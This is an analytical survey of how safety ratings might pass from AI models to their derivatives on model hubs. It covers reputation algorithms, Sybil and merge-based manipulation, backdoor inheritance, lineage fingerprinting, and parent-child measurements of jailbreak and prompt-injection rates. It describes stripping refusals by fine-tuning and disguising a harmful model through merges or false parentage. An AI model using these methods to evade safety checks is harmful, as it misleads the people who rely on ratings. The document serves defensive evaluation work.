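Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, helps explain the trouble with a more general argument: formulas for a node's importance contain hidden assumptions about how things move through a network, so each formula suits only some kinds of movement. He distinguishes flows by the routes they can take and by whether they spread through transfer or copying. PageRank's imaginary reader is on one page at a time, so a visit to one page takes the place of a visit to another. Dividing F's rating between Q and M treats model parameters as if they were transferred in the same way, but they are copied. F loses nothing when someone makes Q from it, and Q is no less safe because M also exists.

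### What changes when models judge one another

EigenTrust is better justified when the links are actual judgements. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how well language models follow a set of values, called a constitution, without giving any model credit for its ancestry. The constitutions include one describing universal kindness and one describing conservatism.

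The method first gives two models the same prompt, usually a question from Reddit. A third model, the judge, comments on each answer in light of the constitution, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge doesn't see which models wrote the answers, and those models don't see the criteria. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and if its preference reverses, the comparison counts as a tie. To rank eight models, EigenBench used about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts.

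A statistical model then estimates how often each judge would choose each candidate's answer as the best. These estimates form a table, T, in which each judge's row adds up to 1, and the final scores solve

tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢTᵢⱼ

This is EigenTrust without pre-trusted members. Every model judges every other, which fills the network with loops and gives it a nonzero solution that is unique once the scores are scaled to add up to 1. A judge's opinion counts for more if its own answers scored well. EigenBench therefore needs a version of the assumption that good conduct and good judgement go together, and the paper acknowledges that this may not always hold. For example, kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but being plain-spoken may not help a model recognise plain speech.

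There is some evidence that the method works. Chang and colleagues applied it to 15 models and a set of graduate-level science questions, without telling the judges which answers were correct. Its ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the ranking by actual accuracy, and a random ranking would come that close about once in 200,000 tries. When judging kindness, the models differed from human volunteers about as much as the volunteers differed from one another.

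One experiment scored six models on a constitution about being loving, including Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it fine-tuned on that constitution. On a scale where 1500 is average, the parent scored 1426, the lowest of the six, and the fine-tuned version scored 1573. This gap means the fine-tuned version's share of the judges' approval was about 2.3 times its parent's. If it had inherited its parent's rating, one of the best two models would have been ranked last.

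The other top model, which scored 1579, was the original Llama with the constitution added to its instructions. It had the same parameters as the model that came last. In a separate test of five language models with five personas each, the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. Kindness is not the same as refusing harmful requests, and instructions may change a model's tone more easily than they override its safety training. But ancestry can't explain differences between two uses of the same parameters.

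EigenBench would not remove the need to test derivatives, because it has to run every model it scores. Each comparison takes five model calls: two for the answers, two for the comments and one for the verdict. The scores also depend on which other models are in the group. When the experimenters added two models to a group of four, Grok 4's score fell from 1501 to 1478, although the model had not changed. EigenBench also measures average behaviour, whereas much safety testing looks for rare but serious failures, such as a successful jailbreak.

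### Giving each kind of modification its own weight

The best reply to these objections is that a lineage graph can record how someone made each derivative as well as its parent. The system can then treat a format conversion differently from a fine-tune that removes refusals.

Changing the damping factor for each kind of link would be a start, but it would not be enough. With a factor of 1 for format conversions, the sixth copy in the chain would correctly keep its rating of 0.90. With a factor of 0 for the removal of refusals, the altered model would get the starting value of 0.50, which is still far too high for a model that refuses almost nothing. The system also needs a constant for each kind of modification:

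child's rating = c + m × parent's rating

For a format conversion, c is 0 and m is 1. For a fine-tune that removes refusals, m might be 0 and c might be 0.05, so the child would get 0.05 however safe its parent was. These last two values are only illustrations, and real ones would have to come from testing parents and their derivatives under identical conditions, with the same prompts, instructions and scoring method. DeepSeek's results for R1 showed that a filter outside the model can change a score by more than 50 points, so comparing a parent's published score with a child's new test result could easily produce a false difference.

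The number of tests needed depends on the question. If the effect of one kind of fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between derivatives, about 100 parent-child pairs would be enough to estimate its average effect to within three points, with 95% confidence. For safety, the rare bad cases matter more than the average. If one derivative in 100 lost most of its refusals, testers would need a random sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would need separate samples for each kind of modification and probably for each model family. Some modifications may also interact in ways that tests of single steps would miss. For example, rounding a fine-tuned model's weights may have a larger effect than rounding its parent's.

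Merges and distilled students also need a weight for each parent. A 50/50 merge of parameters need not behave like the average of its parents. For a web page linked from several trusted pages, Gyöngyi and colleagues suggest taking either the highest or the average score. A cautious safety rating system might start with the lowest parent score until someone had tested enough merges to justify another rule.

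The records may be the hardest part, because Hugging Face's label "finetune" covers both a model trained on medical questions and one trained to stop refusing. Suppose that 95% of the fine-tunes of a base rated 0.90 score 0.85 and the other 5% score 0.05. Their average is 0.81, so a system with only the label would give every one of them that rating, which is 0.04 too low for the harmless majority and 0.76 too high for the dangerous minority. To separate the two groups, the system would need information about the training data or the purpose of the fine-tuning, and the person who has that information is often the one who uploads the model.

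With good records and enough paired tests, a system could give useful estimates for some derivatives by finding the nearest tested ancestor, listing the modifications made since and applying the measured effect of each. This calculation would not use PageRank's division of scores or EigenTrust's method of finding a consensus.

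## Theory: false parentage, manipulation and the spread of blame

Hugging Face relies on uploaders to name their models' parents. If a safety rating passed along these declared links, uploaders would have a reason to misstate parentage, and some could get a better rating without stating anything false.

### Borrowing a good parent's rating

Suppose an uploader trains a model that refuses only 10% of harmful requests, then names F, the chat assistant that refuses 90%, as its parent. Under full inheritance the model gets a rating of 90%, and the uploader only has to add one line to its page. Fingerprinting methods, which compare the parameters of two models, can expose some such false claims. But the uploader could also start from F and train away its refusals. The claim would then be true and pass a fingerprint check, but the rating would be just as wrong.

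Merging offers another way to gain a good rating with genuine parents. Suppose a system rates each merge at the plain average of its parents' ratings. H is a harmful model rated 0.10, and its owner merges it with n reputable models rated 0.90. The result is rated

(0.10 + 0.90n) / (n + 1)

One reputable parent raises the rating to 0.50, three raise it to 0.70 and nine to 0.82. With 64, which would match the largest merge Chen and colleagues found, it reaches 0.89. The owner also decides how much each parent contributes. In the merge with nine reputable models, H could supply 91% of the mixture and the others 1% each, so the result might behave much like H.

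Limiting the number of parents would not prevent this, because the owner can merge repeatedly. In the table below, the owner blends 1% of a model rated 0.90 into H, then blends another 1% into the result, and so on.

| Merges so far | H's share of the parameters | Rating by plain average | Rating weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.70 | 0.12 |
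| 3 | 97% | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.85 | 0.13 |

Weighting by share removes nearly all the gain. For a simple weighted average of public models, anyone can calculate the shares from the parameters, although refinements such as TIES make this harder. Giving a merge the rating of its worst parent would also work, as long as the owner declares H. If the owner leaves H out, a checker has to search all published models for an unknown parent, which is much more work than comparing two models.

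### Why fake relatives defeat symmetric scores

An uploader can also invent relatives for a model. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many false identities to gain influence in a reputation system. This is easy on a model hub, where an account can upload the same parameters under any number of names.

PageRank is easy to manipulate. When scores flow from child to parent, base model B has the highest score in the example family, 3.54. A model with no relatives scores 1.00. If its owner uploads three dummy derivatives, each adds 0.85 to the model's score, bringing it to 3.55, above B's. When scores flow from parent to child, three dummy parents have the same effect.

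Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that the problem extends far beyond PageRank. They studied symmetric scores, which depend only on the pattern of links and not on which node is which. No symmetric score is rank-sybilproof, except a useless one that is the same for every node. With any other symmetric score, somebody can always use fake identities to catch up with a node that used to rank higher.

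Tang (2008) sketches the proof in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*. Suppose an attacker who ranks below a network's leader creates a fake copy of every other node and reproduces all the links. The real network and its copy are then identical and joined at the attacker's node. No honest node has to link to a fake one. Because the leader and its copy occupy identical positions, a symmetric score must rate them equally, so the attacker now controls a node that ties with the leader. Loiseau (2016) reports in *Network Economics* that a stronger version of the theorem shows symmetric scores are vulnerable even to attackers who can add only one fake node.

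### Measuring trust from a chosen source

The copying trick fails if trust must start from a source the user chose, because the attacker's copy of that source has no special status. Max-flow works this way. It treats links as pipes with limited capacity, and a node's score is the largest amount of trust that can flow to it from the source.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) illustrates this with a network of AI agents that pay one another for services. Two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to a group of identities that an attacker controls. The attacker can add identities and raise the capacities between them to 1,000, but no more than 20 units of trust can enter the group.

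Under max-flow, fake identities can't raise an attacker's score, but Loiseau notes that they may still improve its rank. For example, the attacker can cut off any trust that flows through it to a rival. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes max-flow as safe on this point but identifies another problem. If a system measures the flow to one identity at a time, 100 fakes could each score 20 and the attacker could use them all. AgentValve avoids this by reserving capacity for each payment until the buyer reports on the result. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, honest buyers' potential losses stayed within the limit set by the links.

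Lipschitrust, an algorithm from Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, puts a limit on one person's total influence. It runs on Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones to recommend. Some users start with a trust score of 1 because their email addresses come from organisations that don't give addresses to just anyone. Users can also vouch for one another, and the scores solve

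t = min(p + βVᵀt, 1)

Here t is the list of trust scores, and p is 1 for the users trusted from the start and 0 for everyone else. V contains the strength of each vouch, and each user's vouches add up to at most 1. The constant β, which is 0.8 on Tournesol, weakens trust at each step. The minimum caps every score at 1.

To measure the influence of a user u, Hoang and colleagues compare these scores with t⁻ᵘ, the scores that result from deleting all of u's vouches. They prove that

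‖t − t⁻ᵘ‖₁ ≤ β/(1 − β) × t⁻ᵘ(u)

The left side adds up the changes in everybody's trust, and t⁻ᵘ(u) is the trust that u has without those vouches. The fraction is the sum β + β² + β³ + …, which tracks trust as it passes from u to the people u vouches for, then to the people they vouch for, and so on. When β is 0.8, the fraction equals 4. A user with a trust score of 0.1 can therefore change other people's scores by at most 0.4 in total, whether they vouch for one friend or 10,000 fake accounts, and a user with no trust can't change them at all.

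This guarantee doesn't carry over to inherited ratings, because copying a model doesn't reduce its safety. If F had 1,000 identical copies, each should be rated 0.90, for a total of 900. A fixed limit on F's total influence would make most of these ratings too low.

AgentValve and Lipschitrust also rely on honest participants to limit the trust they extend to strangers, but F's developer can't limit who makes derivatives of F, so these methods are better suited to rating people than models. A hub could start from a few trusted laboratories and use Lipschitrust to decide whose test results and statements about parentage to believe.

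### Manipulation in markets for AI agents

Reputation systems for AI agents can be easy to manipulate in practice. The systems below rate agents by feedback or payments rather than descent, so they provide no evidence on whether safety passes from parent to child.

ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a standard for public blockchain registries in which clients can score AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies its first few months on three blockchains, during which it gained more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records.

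| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as part of a Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the flags identify accounts first funded from the same source, so some of the flagged reviewers may be innocent. But the low cost doesn't depend on the flags. A single top score was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, the study's threshold for trust. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate them from there.

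*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to make manipulation more expensive by using payments instead of reviews. The system starts with the service providers a buyer already pays, finds those providers' other customers and looks at where else those customers spend money. A fake customer counts for little unless it pays real money to a provider the buyer already uses.

The team tested Anduin on records of 66 million payments. One version correctly predicted the next new provider for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating this version's ratings cost attackers the equivalent of 20% of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard recommendation method. That could still be a small sum, because the median payment was one cent. The prediction test measures which providers buyers choose, and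 those may not be the safe ones. In a family tree of models, falsely naming F as a parent costs nothing.

### Should a bad derivative lower its parent's rating?

Designers of a rating system also have to decide whether a model's relatives should share the blame when it turns out to be harmful. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) proposes RepuLink, a system that passes blame back to whoever endorsed a badly behaved member. It records endorsements in one network and good and bad experiences in another.

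The system first adds up the negative feedback on each member j, which gives Nⱼ, and turns it into a penalty signal:

xⱼ = 1 − e^(−bNⱼ)

The signal is 0 for a member with no complaints and approaches 1 as they accumulate. The constant b sets how quickly it rises. The penalties for endorsers are then

π = γEx + γ²E²x + γ³E³x + …

Table E lists the strength of every endorsement, scaled so that the strengths for each endorser add up to about 1. The first term penalises direct endorsers, the second penalises the people who endorsed them, and so on. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the blame at each step. Suppose A endorses only B, B endorses only C, and complaints give C a signal of 0.8. With γ at 0.5, B receives a penalty of 0.4 and A a penalty of 0.2.

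A matching formula rewards the endorsers of members who do well. RepuLink subtracts the penalties from the members' reputations, adds the rewards and adjusts the strength of each endorsement. It then passes reputation forward through both networks, much as EigenTrust does.

Wu and Konstantinidis report that RepuLink outperformed five other methods, including PageRank and EigenTrust, on all four of their measures and was similarly efficient. When they tested its parts separately, the rewards caused most of the large changes in rank, while the penalties made more targeted corrections.

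The formulas may work less well for very popular members, because penalties and rewards both level off. If both constants are 0.01, a member with 1,000 points of praise and 500 of complaints produces a reward signal of 1.00 and a penalty signal of 0.99. Reversing the praise and complaints swaps these two numbers. In either case, the member's endorsers would see almost no net effect.

A bigger obstacle to using RepuLink on models is its premise that endorsers choose whom to endorse. Somebody who vouches for a dishonest company could have checked it first, and a penalty encourages them to be more careful. But the developer of an open model may never have seen the derivative that caused the harm, so the only sure way to avoid penalties would be to stop publishing models.

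Upward blame would also make sabotage easy. Suppose a model has ten harmless derivatives, and a competitor uploads 90 more with their refusals removed. If RepuLink treated each derivation as an equal endorsement and γ were 0.5, the parent's penalty could reach 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, even though the parent had not changed.

Derivatives can still provide evidence about their parent. If many derivatives fine-tuned on harmless data stop refusing harmful requests, the parent's safeguards are probably fragile, which matters to the next person who wants to fine-tune it. If the same backdoor appears in several derivatives by unrelated makers, the parent is a likely source. In both cases, testers should examine the parent. They should also report fragility separately from the refusal rate, because F could refuse 90% of harmful requests as published but easily stop refusing them after fine-tuning. A fine-tune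 designed to remove refusals is weaker evidence of fragility, since its maker was trying to defeat the safeguards.

The maker of a harmful derivative chose to create it, so a hub could reasonably lower its trust in that account's other uploads. But the maker can open a new account, which is called whitewashing. Loiseau suggests an entry fee as a deterrent, though on a model hub it would also discourage honest hobbyists. RepuLink keeps the records of members who leave, but this helps only if the system recognises them when they return.

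### Should a parent's defect lower its descendants' ratings?

The case for passing blame down is stronger, because a model may inherit its parent's faults along with its parameters. But the risk depends on the fault and on how the parent was modified. A 4-bit copy will probably keep a backdoor, while long fine-tuning might remove it.

Suppose testers find a backdoor in B, and past experiments show that similar ones survive 60% of fine-tunes. Each fine-tune of B could be labelled as untested, with a 60% chance of containing the backdoor. This would be better than marking them all as faulty, which would be wrong 40% of the time, or ignoring the discovery, which would miss the backdoor in the other 60%. If testers know what triggers the backdoor, they can try the trigger on each descendant and remove the warning from any model that does not respond to it.

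A warning should also name the fault instead of just reducing the rating. The merge M descends from B through both F and S. If a system halved the penalty at each step and added up every route, M would receive a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as a direct child of B. A system that recorded which fault it was passing down could detect that both routes trace back to the same backdoor.

When models inherit warnings as well as good ratings, uploaders are tempted to hide real parents, not only to claim false ones. A developer who honestly named B would then get a worse rating than one who left the parent field blank. A hub could reduce this temptation by rating models of unknown origin no higher than models with an unresolved warning, but this would also penalise developers who had trained a model from scratch and couldn't prove it.

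## Surveys of model hubs: how much of the family tree is known

Even an honest uploader may leave the parent field on a model's page blank, so inherited ratings depend on how complete and how accurate Hugging Face's records of parent models are.

Chen and colleagues' census of 25 June 2025 covered 1.82 million models. Of these, 540,838 had a recorded parent, and another 25,184 had recorded derivatives but no recorded parent. The remaining 1.25 million had no recorded relatives. Models with recorded relatives received 88% of all downloads, so the records cover most of what people use. But most of those downloads were of parent models, and derivatives received only about 15% of the total.

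Rahman, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HuggingGraph*, surveyed the same site five days later and counted far fewer fine-tunes.

| Kind of derivative | Chen and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes, including adapters | 427,475 | 194,465 |
| Quantised copies | 100,564 | 98,143 |
| Merges | 12,799 | 13,028 |

The gap may exist because Rahman and colleagues set out to study language models. In Chen and colleagues' data, more than 90% of the quantised copies and merges with a task label handle text, compared with 58% of the fine-tunes. Missing information may also explain it. Rahman and colleagues found that about 550,000 models had no details beyond a name, and they had to search some pages for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2" to identify a parent.

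### How far a rating would have to travel

The longest chain of descent in Chen and colleagues' data has 40 steps. It runs from Command R, Cohere's language model, to a model named command-r-1-layer. The records label every step as fine-tuning, although that name suggests somebody was removing layers.

The average chain has six steps, but a typical derivative is probably much closer to its oldest ancestor. Chen and colleagues count every route from a model with no recorded parent to a model with no recorded children, and merges multiply the routes. Ten generations of two-parent merges would create 1,024 routes to one model. Merging is the most common operation in 48.5% of the chains, although merges make up only 2% of derivatives.

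Some of the largest families are very shallow. The biggest descends from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba language model with roughly 32,550 descendants, of which 32,497 are direct children. A rating for the base model would have to pass down only one generation to reach nearly all of them.

The family tree also changes quickly. Over 17 weekly snapshots, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 27,311 new models and 6,190 deletions a week. The deletions included 127 parent models a week, which left 528 descendants without a traceable ancestor. Testers can't go back to a deleted parent to check a rating or run a new test.

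Other models change without changing their names. About 8% had a substantive update during the 17 weeks, but Hugging Face's guide asks uploaders only for the parent's name. If testers rated F in March and its developer changed it in April, nobody could tell from the name alone which version a copy came from. Chen and colleagues suggest also recording a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes whenever the file does.

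### A third of popular derivatives name no parent

To check the records, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 378 text models from the most-downloaded tenth. Two reviewers independently looked for each model's real parent in official documentation and code repositories.

In the sample, 177 models named a parent, and 172 of these (97.2%) named the right one. Of the 201 that named no parent, 79 had one. The sample therefore contained 251 derivatives with a parent to record, and 68.5% of them had a correct record. Even large companies sometimes omit the parent. Google's page for gemma-2b-it, for example, did not link to the base model that Google had fine-tuned.

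The rate for the whole site may be lower, because the sample covered only popular models and the reviewers could not find parents that nobody had documented. A blank field is also ambiguous, since it may mean that a developer trained the model from scratch or that the uploader skipped the question. In this sample, 39% of the models with blank fields were derivatives.

If each link had a 68.5% chance of appearing in the records, independently of the others, a three-step chain would be complete 32% of the time and a six-step chain 10% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real gaps probably cluster, since a developer may document a whole series of models or none of it. A missing link also does no harm to inheritance if it lies above the nearest tested ancestor. But if the link between F and its copy Q were missing, Q would lose F's rating, along with any warning about F.

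Recorded links can have misleading labels too. Uploaders declare a merge by listing two or more parents, and they have no label for distillation, so a student's page that listed both its weight parent and its teacher could look like a merge. Format conversions have no label either, and Chen and colleagues found a converted copy of Qwen3-0.6B labelled as a fine-tune. The training data could help show what a fine-tune was for, but only 11 of the 41 models labelled as fine-tunes in the sample listed a dataset.

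### Siblings that resemble each other more than their parent

The records can also show whether related models have similar descriptions. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the metadata of 1.86 million Hugging Face models, including details such as licence, language and task. They counted the terms in each model's metadata, gave rare terms more weight and measured how closely pairs of models matched. This comparison used only families of fine-tunes, leaving out merges, adapters and quantised copies.

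Relatives were much more alike than random pairs, and similarity fell as the number of generations between two models grew. A rating that fades with distance depends on broadly this pattern. However, sibling pairs were more alike than parent-child pairs. If fine-tunes changed at random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would move away from the parent in its own direction. Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tunes tend to change in the same direction.

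They found that the licence changed in 15% of parent-child pairs, usually to a more permissive one, and sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms. Derivatives tended to list fewer languages than their parents and to favour English. Their model pages were on average about half as long, and around 30% contained phrases such as "automatically generated". Documentation therefore becomes sparser further down a family, where a rating system would rely on it most.

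This evidence concerns how people describe models and may be a poor guide to how the models behave. Siblings could have similar metadata because their makers used the same training software, which often fills in some of the fields. But if refusal rates followed the same pattern, a model's tested siblings might predict its rating better than its parent would. The constant c in the earlier formula for each kind of modification could account for a change that siblings share, but letting ratings fade towards the average for all models would miss it.

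### Finding parents that nobody declared

Investigators can also look for missing parents by comparing the models themselves, which works best when they have the models' parameters. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) built 25 small family trees to test such methods. Linking the models with the most similar parameter changes recovered every parent-child pair but did not show which model was the parent.

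Many companies let outsiders use a model without sharing its parameters. Ogawa and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and the model's descendants keep some of this gain. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a base model on maths and then fine-tunes the result on translation. To find the translation model's parent, the method measures how much better the translation model fits each task than each candidate parent does. The gains below are invented.

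| Candidate parent | Gain on maths | Gain on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The score is the largest gain minus either the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger. The maths model scores highest because it differs from the translation model on only one task. If an investigator wrongly treated the translation model as the maths model's parent, the score would be −0.5, because there would be a loss of 0.5 on translation and no gain on maths. The method scores every possible pair this way and chooses the tree with the highest total.

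The method found the right parent for 74% of models when Ogawa and colleagues used the original training examples, but only 56% when they used similar examples the models had not seen. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of these trees. Ogawa and colleagues also assumed that the investigator had every model in the family and knew all the training tasks, and that no models had been merged. These conditions are hard to meet on a public hub. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 77% of the models that should have named a dataset did not.

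*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) identifies related models by their shared mistakes, using only the suspect model's written answers. It selects multiple-choice questions to which a known model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models seldom give, then puts the same questions to the suspect. On 40 such questions, Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its Instruct version 39 times but agreed with the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B only 10 times. In the full test of 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated ones.

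An error rate of 1% may be acceptable for checking one suspected parent, but it is high for a search. Comparing a model of unknown origin with all 25,184 root models in Chen and colleagues' census would produce about 250 false matches. Stemma also doesn't show which of two related models came first, and its tests assume that nobody has altered the model being checked to avoid detection.

### Testing a claim of parentage

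An investigator with the parameters of two models can test whether one descends from the other. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, do this by constructing a third model:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P and θ_C are the parameters of the claimed parent and child, and θ₀ those from which the parent's training began. The constructed model represents what the child lost or altered during fine-tuning. For language models, all three models answer the same 300 questions five times each, and the method converts their answers into lists of numbers. A small neural network then combines the child's list with the constructed model's list. If the result closely matches the parent's list, the method accepts the claim.

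Shang and colleagues tested this method on 27 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and 51 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the Llama family, it recognised 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. For Qwen, the figures were 99% and 1%. An earlier method recognised only 80% of the true Llama relationships and wrongly accepted 33% of the false ones. The results are strong but cover only two families, and the method must first be trained on pairs whose relationship is already known. The paper's theorem presents the match as a necessary condition for descent, so failing the test is evidence against a claimed relationship, but passing it does not prove the claim.

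The match gets weaker with each generation. In families of image classifiers, typical scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and grandchild, and 0.39 to 0.45 over three generations. Unrelated pairs scored at most about 0.20. These scores measure how much of the ancestor's knowledge survives, which makes them a poor basis for discounting inherited safety ratings, because a language model could keep nearly all of that knowledge and still lose its refusals.

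Distillation makes descent harder to detect. Shang and colleagues trained small image classifiers to imitate a fine-tuned model with a different design. The detection method recognised 76% of the relationships when the classifiers were fairly accurate and 36% when they were poor imitations. They call the 76% result almost perfect detection, although the method missed about one relationship in four.

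### What the Nemotron and Qwen study adds

All these methods look for similarity, but two models can become similar without descent if they learned from the same data or the same teacher. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that one common group of methods compares models' internal representations and treats high similarity as evidence of a relationship.

NVIDIA made some of its Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models and others from its own models. In the Cisco and VAIL report on model origins, Chang and colleagues checked whether two fingerprinting tools gave results consistent with this documented ancestry. Cisco's tool compares features of the models' parameters, and VAIL's compares how models respond to fixed text. Cisco sells AI security products, and both companies were testing their own tools, so they had an interest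 in a positive result.

For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in each company's catalogue (the nearest 15 of 184 for Cisco and 100 of 1,159 for VAIL) and calculated what share were Qwen models.

| Starting parameters of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
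| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Qwen models were 1.74 times as common near the Nemotron models built on Qwen as in Cisco's catalogue overall (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02), and 1.89 times as common as in VAIL's (1.53 to 2.24), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence was weaker for all Nemotron models together. Cisco's ratio was 1.27 (0.99 to 1.56), and the interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference from the catalogue.

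Individual models vary widely around these averages. In Cisco's data, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own parameters. The two groups clearly differ on average, but this measure could not settle a dispute about one model's parentage.

The models built on NVIDIA's own parameters also show how similarity can mislead. VAIL's tool found more Qwen models near them than expected from its catalogue, but Cisco's did not. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, so these Nemotron models may have learned to behave like Qwen without inheriting its parameters. Chang and colleagues could not distinguish this explanation from differences between the tools and catalogues. They also warn that the confidence intervals may be too narrow because the catalogues were not random samples and some models were close variants of one another.

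Confirming a model's ancestry does not establish whether the model is safe. Chang and colleagues point out that ancestry can show how a flaw might have reached a model, but only separate testing can establish whether it did. Testing is also needed to establish whether a model has kept the qualities that earned its ancestor a good rating.

### What should count as descent

Cisco has also published the Model Provenance Constitution, a set of definitions meant to help reviewers decide consistently whether two models are related. The definitions cover training from existing parameters, distillation, mechanical changes such as quantisation and merging, exact copying, and any chain of these. The document also lists eight kinds of resemblance that don't count. For example, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B share a name and a developer, but they are not related under these rules because neither model's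 parameters came from the other.

Distillation is hard to fit into a definition based on parameters. The Constitution counts a teacher as its student's ancestor, while Shang and colleagues say distillation ends the line of descent because the student inherits no parameters. The Constitution also excludes training on synthetic data, which makes the R1 students hard to classify and leaves out one way some traits can pass between models.

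NVIDIA trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. Chang and colleagues put AceReason in the Qwen group, which correctly describes where its parameters came from. But a rating system that used only this label would not account for R1's influence.

The Constitution accepts three kinds of evidence for a relationship: official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the model files, and authoritative third-party analysis. Similar designs and names are not enough, and Chang and colleagues add that statistical similarity alone is not enough either. When the evidence is unclear, reviewers should treat the models as unrelated. Cisco argues that a false match can lead to a licensing accusation or a security alert, whereas later checks can catch a missed relationship.

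This default works well for good ratings, since a model of doubtful parentage would get no credit for its supposed ancestor's test. It works less well for warnings. If testers find a backdoor in B and a fingerprint suggests that an undocumented model descends from it, treating the two as unrelated could leave people using a model with the same backdoor. A hub could instead require a safety test after a fingerprint match, but demand stronger evidence of descent before considering whether to pass on a good rating.

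## Tests of published derivatives against their parents

Besides their census, Chen and colleagues checked whether derivatives behave like their parents. They ran the same tests on both models in 105 parent-child pairs from Hugging Face. The children were 75 fine-tunes, 12 quantised copies and eight merges, which were paired with more than one parent.

They measured three risks on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The hallucination rate is the share of 10,000 passages from news articles for which a model's output was unfaithful to the source. (The paper's formula counts the faithful passages instead, but that is probably a slip, since the text treats a higher rate as worse.) The jailbreak success rate comes from AdvBench, a set of 520 test cases on harmful topics such as violence and cybercrime. The prompt injection rate is the share of 4,900 attempts in which instructions planted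 in a text diverted a model from its user's task.

### Full fine-tunes and adapters

The team started with the 100 fine-tuning links with the most combined downloads between parent and child. It dropped 25 because one of the models lacked a published prompt template, the input format a chat model expects. It then sorted the other 75 by method. The table shows how much each risk rose or fell from parent to child.

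| Change in risk | Full fine-tuning (19) | PEFT (16) | Other or unclear (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.21 to 0.07, median −0.06 | −0.01 to 0.00, median 0.00 | median 0.00 |
| Jailbreaks | −0.15 to 0.36, median −0.03 | −0.09 to 0.01, median −0.04 | median −0.02 |
| Prompt injection | 0.16 to 0.36, median 0.22 | −0.08 to 0.03, median 0.00 | median 0.11 |

PEFT models stayed close to their parents on all three tests. Full fine-tunes were consistently easier to divert with planted instructions than their parents, and typically 22 more attempts out of 100 succeeded. At least half of the full fine-tunes became slightly harder to jailbreak, but the jailbreak rate for one rose by 0.36, or about 187 more successes in 520 attacks.

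The ranges come from box plots and probably leave out the most extreme models. Chen and colleagues mention outliers among the PEFT models on prompt injection, where the risk occasionally rose or fell sharply. So the narrow range for PEFT describes most adapters but not these outliers.

Going by these ranges, if a parent has a jailbreak success rate of 0.20, an adapter made from it would have a rate between 0.11 and 0.21, and a full fine-tune could have a rate between 0.05 and 0.56. The median changes for the two methods are almost the same, −0.04 and −0.03. A rating system that stored only the typical effect of each method would therefore give both derivatives nearly the same rating, even though the parent's score predicts the adapter's rate much more closely than the full fine-tune's. The system would also have to store how widely each method's results vary.

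The paper's summary makes stronger claims than these results support. The paper describes full fine-tuning in its introduction as amplifying risks, and tells developers that the method often raises jailbreak and prompt injection risks by up to 50%. The data support a general increase only for prompt injection. The median changes for hallucination and jailbreaks are both negative, and no increase within the reported ranges exceeds 36 percentage points.

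Chen and colleagues also recommend PEFT to developers who put safety first. A comparison of published models can't justify that recommendation, because developers choose their own method. People who train a small adapter may also want a smaller change, such as a different tone of voice, while those who retrain every parameter may be teaching the model a new skill. If so, part of the difference between the two groups of models comes from their developers' goals.

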